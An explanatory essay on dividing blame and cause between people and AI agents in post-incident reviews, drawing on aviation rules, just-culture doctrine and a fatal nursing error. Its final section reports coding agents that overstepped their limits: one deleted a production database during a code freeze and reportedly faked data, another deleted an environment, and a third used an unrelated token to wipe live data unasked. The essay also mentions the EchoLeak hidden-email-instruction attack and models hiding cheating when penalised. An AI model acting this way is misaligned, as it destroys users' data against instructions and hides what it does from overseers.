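# Assigning fault across humans and AI agents in post-incident reviews of mixed teams

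## What a post-incident review is asked to decide

An organisation or public authority holds a post-incident review after something goes wrong, to find out what happened and decide what to do about it. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have done this for decades. They now also review incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. An agent is rarely the only cause of harm. It usually belongs to a mixed team, in which the actions of people and of automated systems or AI agents jointly produce an outcome.

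Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customer database. One night the agent proposes a change and labels it a routine clean-up. An engineer eleven hours into a shift reads the label but not the code, and approves the change. Until that spring, a second engineer also had to approve every such change, but a manager dropped the rule because it slowed the team down. The change deletes the records of four thousand customers, and the newest backup is a week old.

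"Whose fault was it?" is the natural thing to ask, and it runs four questions together.

The first question is what caused the harm. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. The agent's proposal and the engineer's approval both qualify, because without either one the customers would still have their data. The manager's decision qualifies only if a second engineer would have caught the mistake, which nobody can now check. The backup schedule also contributed, since with a fresh backup the harm would have been limited to an hour's work. This question concerns causal contribution, which is the difference an action or omission made to the harm, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it.

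Who deserves blame is a separate question, because it depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what others had a right to expect of them. The engineer's approval was as necessary to the loss as the agent's proposal. But if the company schedules eleven-hour shifts with forty approvals in each, the engineer may deserve little blame. Someone can also deserve blame without causing a loss. A colleague who approved a different change that night, also without reading it, was just as careless even though that change did no harm.

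A post-incident review is also asked to decide who has to pay for the harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes how tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats AI like any other object that can cause harm and allocates responsibility by causation, foreseeability and duty of care. Contracts and insurance also affect who pays. The company may owe its customers compensation even if nobody inside it behaved badly.

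Finally, the review is asked to decide what should change. The best fix may have little to do with the people under discussion. A daily backup, or a one-day delay before any deletion takes effect, would protect customers the next time an engineer is tired or a proposal is odd, and the company can adopt either without settling who was to blame.

### Why aviation keeps safety and blame apart

The best-known model for separating these questions comes from aviation. Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, contains the standards for investigating accidents. Under standard 3.1, prevention is the sole objective of an investigation: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, reproduces this wording in *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022). Slides from SKYbrary also include standard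 5.4.1, which requires the investigation to be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame or liability.

Courts and employers can still pursue blame, but they have to do it separately, with their own evidence where possible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) includes this separation in its definition of "causes", which are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident; "the identification of causes does not imply the assignment of fault". The investigating authority must also be independent of the bodies that certify aircraft, license crews or run air traffic control, and may not take instructions from anyone. In the United States, investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have no adverse parties and do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame, according to the federal rule in FindLaw's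 *Nature of investigation*. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board report in civil suits for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court struck out a report on that ground, along with the passages of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

The slides from SKYbrary give two reasons for the separation. It protects credibility, and proceedings against staff can cut off records that later investigations depend on. The people who know most about an error are often the people who made it, and they have every reason to say less if they could lose a licence or a job over what they say. An inquiry that serves both purposes therefore loses testimony, and the next inquiry loses more. A combined inquiry is probably narrower too, since investigators looking for someone to charge can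 stop once they have found someone. It may also be unfair to the accused, because safety investigators speculate freely about contributing factors and their inquiry lacks the protections of a trial.

The separation has drawbacks and gaps. In AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, a lawyer points out that pilots and their families rarely become parties to an NTSB investigation, while the makers of the airframe and the engine get access and give their views on the final report. Confidentiality is also limited, and workshop slides from ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, set out a balancing test for releasing protected records to a court. The deciding authority must first find that a material fact cannot be established without the record, and then weigh the competing interests, including any sign of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. Final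 reports are public, and according to the same slides, some national courts have reportedly used them to establish responsibility, which their writers are told to avoid doing.

A written rule does not guarantee an inquiry. In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 after states had broken off some investigations or handed them to other organisations, leaving final reports late or missing. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence and includes guidance on handling conflicts of interest, for example by delegating the investigation to another state.

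Software companies have borrowed the idea in the blameless post-mortem, which studies the conditions behind an incident and names no culprit. O'Reilly's *Embracing the Human Elements*, a chapter of advice on such reviews, rules out human error as a "cause" and warns that fear of reprimand makes teams withhold information, but it does not excuse gross negligence. Software mostly lacks an independent authority like aviation's. In the invented case, the manager who dropped the second approval could well chair the review and also decide on the engineer's next promotion.

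### What knowing the ending does to a judgment

Reviewers know how an incident ended, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Most of the outcomes presented as true in the experiment were actually false, but they had the same effect. Being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result failed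 to undo the effect.

The replication record for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success with 890 participants in 2021 and two lower-profile failures in 2024 and 2025. However, *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on the bias, as well as psychologists who regard it as robust. The effect is probably real, but its size in any particular post-incident review is unknown.

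Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it with medical decisions and gambles in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of those experiments with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision to operate scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed the bias.

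The severity of an outcome can also influence incident reviewers. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Participants chose punitive recommendations 42 times after incidents with little or no harm and 67 times after deaths. Of the 41 patient safety experts, six chose at least one punitive measure when there was no serious harm, and ten did so when the patient died. Participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable whatever the outcome, which may reflect hindsight bias, since they all knew that something had gone wrong.

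These two studies measured different kinds of responsibility. In the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, people rated the physician's responsibility for the decision to operate, and they held the physician *more* responsible after a success. Lea and colleagues asked how responsible staff were for causing an incident. "Responsible" can mean that a decision was yours, that you caused something, or that you should answer for it. If a review doesn't specify which meaning applies, people will answer different questions.

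For the engineer the lesson is uncomfortable. Had the backup been an hour old, the same unread approval would have earned a shrug.

### What an AI agent changes

Unlike with a human engineer, investigators can copy an AI agent, start the copy from a recorded point and change one condition, such as the wording of its instructions, to see whether it acts differently. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that rebuilding an incident may require the same model version and running environment, and sometimes access to the model's internals. The developer controls most of that.

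Agents also leave long logs. A full log contains the instructions, web pages and other material the agent took in, its actions, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they act. This is far more than a pilot or a nurse leaves behind, but the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing, so a company that noticed in the sixth week that its records were missing could be too late to recover them.

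The same authors use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025, to show what outsiders miss. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant give away confidential data. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, and these two faults call for different repairs.

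An AI agent cannot be punished in the ordinary sense because it has no salary, licence or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, but these are decisions about what should change rather than punishments. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for finding ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable, especially where the owner has died or hides behind shell companies. This is a serious proposal for agents on the internet with no reachable owner, but it is less useful for a workplace review, where everyone knows whose agent it was.

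Aviation investigators worry that frightened witnesses will withhold evidence. With AI agents, that worry shifts to the developer, which holds the evidence and, as Ezell and colleagues observe, has poor incentives to share some of what it finds. A similar problem can arise in the model itself. Ezell and colleagues cite work in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the misbehaviour.

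The people around an agent are also more dispersed than a cockpit crew. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) distinguishes an AI system's developer, deployer and user. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. In the database case, the company is the deployer and its engineer is the user, while the developer may be a firm that knows of neither. The developer controls the training, the deployer controls the permissions and the user controls the final click.

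This scattering adds to a worry among philosophers about the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no person had enough control over the machine, or foresight of what it would do, to be fairly held responsible. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for learning machines, whose behaviour their makers cannot fully predict.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to present-day agents, claiming that the law cannot hold the AI responsible because it lacks legal personhood, and that neither the developer nor the user could predict what it would do. The claim about prediction is weaker than it sounds, because negligence generally depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The developer could not foresee this deletion, but anyone can foresee that an agent with permission to delete will sometimes delete the wrong thing. In the database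 case, several people each had a little control. This is the older "problem of many hands", and a review has to find some way of dividing responsibility among them.

### Three ways of answering

Under the doctrine of just culture, an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but does punish gross negligence and wilful violations. Reviewers applying it to the engineer would consider whether another competent engineer, as tired and as busy, could have done the same. The doctrine developed around human professionals, and a fatal drug error at an automated hospital cabinet helps show how it works when a machine contributed to the mistake.

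A second approach starts from distrust of root-cause analysis, which traces an incident back to the causes said to be fundamental. Critics argue that the investigator chooses whether to stop at the engineer, the manager, or whoever set the targets that made the manager drop the rule. This argument matters most when an investigator can blame either the AI for acting or the user for allowing it, as in the cases where coding agents have deleted live data.

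Other researchers try to calculate how much responsibility each factor bears and, separately, how much blame each party deserves given what it believed at the time. They do this with a causal model, which sets out how each factor depends on the others. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems of many AI agents, is similar in spirit because it seeks to attribute harm causally from the agents' recorded conduct. This approach makes the assumptions explicit, but it can produce a precise number from a questionable model. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which involved two crews, a controller and an automatic warning system, is complicated enough to illustrate both the benefit and the risk.

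Each approach is harder to apply to cases it was not made for. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard case for any measure of blame that depends on what people believed beforehand. A jury had to assign percentages of fault to Tesla and a driver without a formula. Experiments show whether ordinary people divide blame as the theories recommend. Two incidents from 2026, one with OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and one in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, add the decisions of those in charge and the chance to run the agent again to what a review must consider.

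## A fatal drug error at an automated cabinet, and just culture

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, gave Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, a paralysing drug instead of the sedative a doctor had ordered. Murphey died early the next morning. Vaught had taken the drug from an automated dispensing cabinet, which keeps drugs locked up and lets nurses search for them on a screen. Such a cabinet is far simpler than an AI agent, but its design affected which drug she took.

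### From the order to the injection

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) gives a detailed account of the case. The agency's inspectors visited the hospital ten months after the death, following a complaint. Murphey had come in with bleeding in the brain, but she was alert. While waiting for a scan, she asked for something for her claustrophobia. The order for Versed, a sedative, went into the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later.

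Vaught could not find Versed in the cabinet because the cabinet defaulted to generic names, and Versed is a brand name for midazolam. She used the override, which lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, and typed "VE". The screen listed vecuronium, a drug that leaves a patient unable to breathe without a ventilator. A red box warned that overrides were for urgent orders. At 2:59 she took the vecuronium, which was the first drug on the list.

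Vecuronium comes as a powder and Versed as a liquid, and Vaught noticed the difference, according to Relias Media's *Nurse's Criminal Conviction Could Chill Safety Investigations*. She turned the vial over to read the mixing directions and, by her account, did not re-check the name. The red cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She injected the drug and left for the emergency department, and nobody monitored Murphey. The emergency call came at 3:29. When a colleague later read the vial and told Vaught what it was, she went straight to the doctors and said the mistake was hers.

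Vaught's defence was that overriding was normal. Her attorney told Fortune (2022) that software problems were interfering with communication between the cabinets, the patient records and the pharmacy. The Nation's *In Criminalizing Error, We Are Doomed to Repeat Our Mistakes* reports her testimony that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides as a workaround, and that caring for Murphey over three days had required at least 20 overrides. It also reports that she overrode at least five warnings and admitted to being complacent and distracted.

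The inspectors found that the hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but gave no guidance on monitoring patients who received it. The hospital began training staff in response to the death more than two months later. A doctor phoned the county medical examiner about the death, but the inspectors found no record that the doctor mentioned the drug error. They also concluded that the hospital had failed to analyse all the causes or to add enough protection around overrides.

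The hospital had taken vecuronium off the override list in March 2018. Since the inspection, it has also required nurses who want a paralysing drug to type "PARA", which brings up only the four drugs of that kind. They also see a warning that the patient must be on a ventilator. Other safeguards had existed elsewhere for some time. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit cited by The Hill, a five-letter search and barcode scanning in every department would have made the mistake less likely. At Vanderbilt, barcode scanning in radiology was still pending when the inspectors came.

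Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. On 25 March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult (Michigan Public, 2022). The workplace-safety writer Jordan Barab notes that the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide and that she had already lost her licence. The Daily Herald's *Ex-nurse sentenced to probation in patient medication death* reports that in May the judge gave her three years' probation with judicial diversion, which lets a defendant clear the conviction by completing probation.

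### How just culture sorts an unsafe act

The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, rejects both obvious policies. Punishing every unsafe act regardless of circumstances would be unacceptable, and so would a blanket amnesty, because staff know that a few acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserve a penalty. To find those few he offers a decision tree. Reviewers apply it separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident:

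1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it is sabotage or something like it, and probably too serious for the organisation to handle alone.
2. If not, had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? Culpability is high unless there was a medical reason.
3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? This may be a reckless violation if the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. Otherwise the system induced it.
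4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If not, the error may be negligent, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains it.
5. If a comparable person would have done the same, the error is blameless, though someone with a history of unsafe acts may need training or counselling.

Step 4 is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. Reviewers ask whether someone with similar qualifications and experience would have acted differently in the person's place, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston thinks faulting the person would only hide flaws in the system and "blame one of the victims".

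Reason also suggests asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar error. He presents this as an addition to the test, but it is much more lenient. Suppose one competent nurse in fifty would make a particular mistake on a busy afternoon. A replacement would probably have done better, so the nurse who made it fails Johnston's version. But no honest colleague could be sure of avoiding the mistake, so the same nurse passes Reason's. The tree gives no figure for how common a mistake must be before it stops being blameworthy.

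The order of the steps also affects how an inquiry treats people. An older decision tree for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), among the documents of the Thirlwall Inquiry, began with deliberate harm and ended with the substitution test. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, from May 2025, puts that test first. Managers may use the tool only after a review of the wider system has begun and has raised concerns about an individual, so most staff should never face its questions about motives, drink or drugs.

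David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, brought just culture to American hospital executives in a 2001 primer. It described four kinds of conduct, which Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) lists as human error, negligent conduct, reckless conduct and knowing violations. A simpler version has three classes, each with its own response, and the online course provider Sophia sets them out in a table adapted from Marx:

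- **Human error** is a slip or mistake that the person did not choose. The response is to console the person and change the conditions that produced the error.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a choice whose risk the person believes to be insignificant or justified, such as drifting above the speed limit until it feels normal. The response is coaching.
- **Reckless behaviour** is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The response is a sanction.

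These classes don't depend on the outcome, so a person who makes a slip should be consoled even if it kills someone, and a person who acts recklessly should be sanctioned even if nobody is harmed.

In European aviation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines just culture as one in which "front-line operators or other persons" are not punished for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Article 16(10), as the web page *European Union Regulations* reproduces it, removes protection for wilful misconduct and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

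### The Vaught case under each scheme

The red box limited overrides to urgent orders, and a sedative for a scheduled scan was hardly urgent, so under Reason's tree Vaught probably broke a procedure knowingly when she used the override. If nurses could not get drugs in time without overriding, the procedure was unworkable and the system induced the violation. If they could, the violation may have been reckless. In Marx's scheme, the override looks like at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices says practitioners use the override function every day in hospitals with such cabinets, though the local prosecutors had made it central to the indictment.

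Picking vecuronium from the list was a human error, and Marx's response to human error is to console the person who made it. Reason would judge the slip more harshly if the override was a real violation. He considers a slip more culpable when the person was knowingly breaking safe procedures, because breaking them makes both errors and bad consequences more likely.

The unread label is the hardest part to excuse. Vaught missed the name on the vial, the warning on the cap and the significance of the powder. Another nurse might easily have missed any one of these. If one nurse in five would miss each sign, and the misses were independent, one in 125 would miss all three. The true share would be higher, because a nurse who is sure she is holding Versed can easily explain away a powder, and the same false belief can defeat every later check. But nurses read labels so that they do not have to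 rely on such beliefs. Vaught probably fails Johnston's version of the test for not reading the label, and passes Reason's more lenient one.

Marx and the European rule also differ on how to label the conduct. For Marx, a sanction requires conscious disregard of the risk, and the acquittal on the reckless charge suggests that the jury found none. David Ring, a surgeon who worked in quality and safety, says in AORN's *Lessons Learned From the RaDonda Vaught Ruling* that anyone who thinks the case was reckless should specify which parts were. The European wording is arguably broader, because someone can fail profoundly in a professional duty without noticing the danger. In a statement after the verdict, quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Thinking Aloud*, the Nashville prosecutors said that this was not a "momentary" mistake and that the care fell far below the standard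 of a reasonable and prudent nurse. That comes close to describing gross negligence. The same conduct could therefore lead to coaching under Marx's three classes and lose its protection under the European rule, although both are called just culture.

Lastly, she left the patient unmonitored. The hospital said nothing about monitoring, which counts in her favour under every scheme, but only partly, because patients also need monitoring after Versed.

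### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects that all these schemes treat the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct as if it already existed. He argues that people draw the line, and that what matters is who has the authority to draw it. Whoever judges an act "negligent" or "reckless" does so afterwards, with their own interests and their own knowledge of the work.

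The Vaught case gives him a good deal of support. Prosecutors saw a crime in an override that medication-safety specialists considered routine. The specialists said in a statement, reprinted in For The Record (2019), that the mistake could have happened in many other hospitals. Europe has a similar problem even with a written definition. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) complained that many member states interpret "gross negligence" differently. It welcomed a compromise text that dropped the term, but the final definition kept it. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a student thesis at Lund University, concluded that a single European understanding of the boundary was unrealistic.

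In Dekker's restorative alternative, reviewers begin by asking who is hurt, what they need and whose responsibility it is to meet that need. In Nashville this would have meant at least an early meeting between Vaught and the family. Instead, she first apologised to them at her sentencing, more than four years after the death, as The Hospitalist (2022) reported. But the family's needs were not simple. Murphey's son said his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, while her widower wanted the maximum sentence, according to Daily Nurse.

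A restorative process can hear both men, but somebody still has to decide whether Vaught may go on giving drugs to patients. Reason's objection to no-blame policies also applies here. An organisation that never draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour loses the trust of staff who see a colleague behave outrageously and keep the job. I don't think Dekker denies this.

The practical dispute is over who should decide. The NHS tool partly resolves this by requiring a patient-safety specialist and someone from the workforce team to use it together, so that neither the line manager nor the workforce team decides alone.

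### Whether punishment silences staff

The main practical argument for just culture is that people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes. Hundreds of health workers rallied outside the court at Vaught's sentencing to warn that criminalising errors would lead to deaths. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

Reason gives figures from two aviation reporting schemes. British Airways promised to consider discipline only where no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have acted that way, which is a kind of substitution test. Reports from flight crews more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reports to NASA's scheme for American pilots, which offers limited immunity from penalties, grew from about 400 a month to more than 2,000.

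Neither scheme had a comparison group, and both did more than protect staff from punishment. They also kept reports confidential, made them easy to file and told staff what came of them, and any of these could have raised the number of reports. The European Commission likewise found that reporting increased under the 2014 regulation, which also made reporting mandatory. The Commission noted difficulties in applying the just-culture provisions.

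NASA's immunity also excludes accidents and criminal offences. Its success shows that pilots will admit to near misses when they are protected, but gives little evidence about whether prosecuting someone after a death makes colleagues hide their own errors. Vaught reported her error at once, so any deterrent effect would have to be found in what other nurses did after her trial.

More reports do not guarantee fewer accidents either. In a Swedish study that Reason describes, workers made more suggestions under a new reporting scheme, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. After staff learned to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

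### What carries over to an AI agent

It is not obvious how protection from punishment would apply to an AI agent, but it still matters for the people who work with the agent. In the invented database case, the most useful witness might be an engineer who nearly approved a similar deletion a month earlier. That engineer will report the near miss only if it is safe to do so.

Marx's three responses have rough equivalents for AI agents. A developer can retrain an agent that makes errors, a company can narrow the permissions of one that takes unjustified risks, and either can withdraw one that disregards serious danger. But the class of conduct matters much less in choosing a response than it does for people. Marx reserves sanctions for conscious disregard because punishing an honest mistake is unfair to the person who made it. Removing an agent's permission to delete records is not unfair to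 it in that way, so the company can act on the chance of another deletion and the damage it would do, without first establishing what the agent was aware of. Retraining also affects more than coaching does, since it can change every copy of a model at once, for better or worse.

The substitution test changes most when applied to an agent, because investigators can run it as an experiment. They couldn't send fifty nurses back to the cabinet at 2:59 pm with the same patient waiting, but with the right records they can start an agent fifty times from the same point and count how often it proposes the deletion. The count would also expose an ambiguity in the human test, because an agent that deletes the records in three runs out of fifty usually behaves differently, but can't be relied on to do so.

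A comparable replacement is harder to define for an agent, though. If investigators substitute a copy of the same model and it does the same thing every time, the agent formally passes the test. With a nurse, that result would shift attention from the individual to the system, but an agent's copies all share the same training, which may be at fault, so passing could be evidence of a defective product. Investigators would learn more by also substituting other developers' models and competent human engineers. If nearly all of them propose the deletion, the instructions or the database are probably to blame, but if only one model does, its developer may be.

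Protecting people from blame can also shift fault onto the agent. A review that calls the engineer's approval a system-induced error has to specify what in the system induced it, and the agent is a convenient answer because it has no career to damage and no legal representation. If the review settles on the agent, a doctrine meant to protect the engineer also protects management, because the review overlooks the manager who dropped the second approval and whoever gave the agent permission to delete.

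According to the inspectors' interviews, Vanderbilt's risk and quality staff first checked whether something was wrong with the cabinet, then pointed to the many things the nurse had done. The cabinet may well have worked as its makers intended, but a machine can contribute to harm without malfunctioning. One that offers a paralysing drug after the user types two letters makes a fatal slip easier. An AI agent that follows its instructions perfectly can also make it easier for a tired engineer to slip. The engineer may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame for a system they barely controlled.

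Clearing one party does not by itself show that the other is at fault, since reviewers don't have to assign a fixed total of blame. The European definition protects "other persons" as well as front-line operators, so reviewers can apply its standard to managers and developers. In the database case, they would consider whether another competent manager, under the same pressure to speed up the team, would also have dropped the second approval.

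## Coding agents that deleted live data, and the search for a root cause

Investigators use root-cause analysis to find fundamental causes that an organisation can remove to prevent a repeat. Where they stop looking can determine who gets blamed. Three incidents with coding agents, which write and run software for a user, illustrate this.

### Replit's unenforced freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software company founders, spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from plain-language requests. He ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the live data. By SaaStr's count, that was 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

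The agent could reach this data because Replit apps used "a single database for both development and live customer data", according to a Replit announcement quoted by PulseAugur. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and SaaStr says enforcing one was impossible on Replit. SaaStr also says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) places Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings after a complaint that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 fictional people, so some of the warnings may have been about fake data.

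Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025), and NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a post-mortem. Replit began separating development from production databases automatically. It also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. In its account, SaaStr also asked "Our fault?", because nobody there had imagined that the test and live versions shared a database.

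### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro interrupted a service at AWS, the company's cloud business, for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The reports describe an outage rather than data loss.

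Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off a change, but this check was missing because Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service, used by customers to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Its statement does not include the instruction the engineers gave Kiro or address the reported choice to delete the environment.

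Amazon's statements about a second incident are hard to reconcile. It told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The statements could both be true if the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

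### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file, and a single request deleted the live database in nine seconds.

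Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says nothing warned him it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms much of this. The token had access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface other software uses to send requests, deleted data immediately.

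The two accounts differ on the tokens and the backups. Crane says every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and none is limited to managing domains. Crane wrote that the deletion had also erased the backups, leaving a usable copy that was three months old. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies for disasters. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, when Crane announced the recovery in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

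Deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and Railway delays the deletion of backups too. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and postponed discussing the model's responsibility.

### Asking why five times, twice

The "five whys" is the simplest form of root-cause analysis. It comes from Toyota. Taiichi Ohno, who developed the company's production system, taught it with the example of a machine that had stopped. A fuse had blown because a bearing ran dry, the bearing ran dry because a pump was failing, and the pump was failing because nothing kept metal scraps out of it. Replacing the fuse would have fixed the machine for a while, but fitting a strainer to the pump kept the scraps out.

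Here is the method applied to PocketOS by someone interested in what the customer did:

1. Why did the rental firms lose their bookings? The agent deleted PocketOS's production volume.
2. Why could it do that? It had found a token with access to the whole Railway account.
3. Why could it find one? PocketOS kept the token in a file the agent could read.
4. Why did PocketOS keep such a powerful token there? Nobody at the company knew what else it could do.
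5. Why did nobody know? Apparently PocketOS did not check its credentials before letting an agent work near them.

The root cause is poor security at PocketOS, and the remedy is for customers to take more care. Someone interested in the vendor could start from the same loss:

1. Why did the rental firms lose their bookings? The agent deleted PocketOS's production volume.
2. Why did one request do so much damage? Railway's API deleted volumes at once, with no way to undo it.
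3. Why was there no undo, when the dashboard had one? Customers' automated scripts relied on the API to act immediately.
4. Why did Railway think that was safe? It had built the API for engineers who knew what they were deleting.
5. Why had it not reconsidered? Customers had begun arriving through AI agents, and Railway had not yet adapted the API to them.

Now the root cause is Railway's design, and the remedy is a delay. In a third chain, the investigator could ask why the agent did not check with Crane first, and trace the root cause to Cursor or Anthropic. The answers in both lists are plausible, and most come from the parties themselves. The culprit changes because the investigator chose a different second answer and stopped at a party who could be expected to do better.

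In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described when investigators stop looking for causes. They stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of abnormality that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they know how to cure. Reports seldom state these stop rules. A misconfigured role satisfies both of the last two, because cloud engineers have seen the problem before and know how to fix it.

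The facts also do not support the contrast in Amazon's "user error, not AI". The role was probably a but-for cause, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions. If the reports are right, Kiro's choice was a but-for cause too, and finding one does not rule out the other. Amazon's better argument is that another tool or a person could have done the same. This is a substitution test for the tool, and its result depends on whether a competent engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, which is relevant to its general policy but does not establish what such an engineer would have done.

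Companies that sell AI tools have a commercial reason to end the search for a root cause at the user. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of putting the reputation of its AI tools ahead of its engineers. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, writes as a satirist, but his second example lends the accusation some support. In March 2026 Amazon said that only one of several recent incidents on its shopping site involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from outdated documentation, so another investigator could have named the advice as the root cause.

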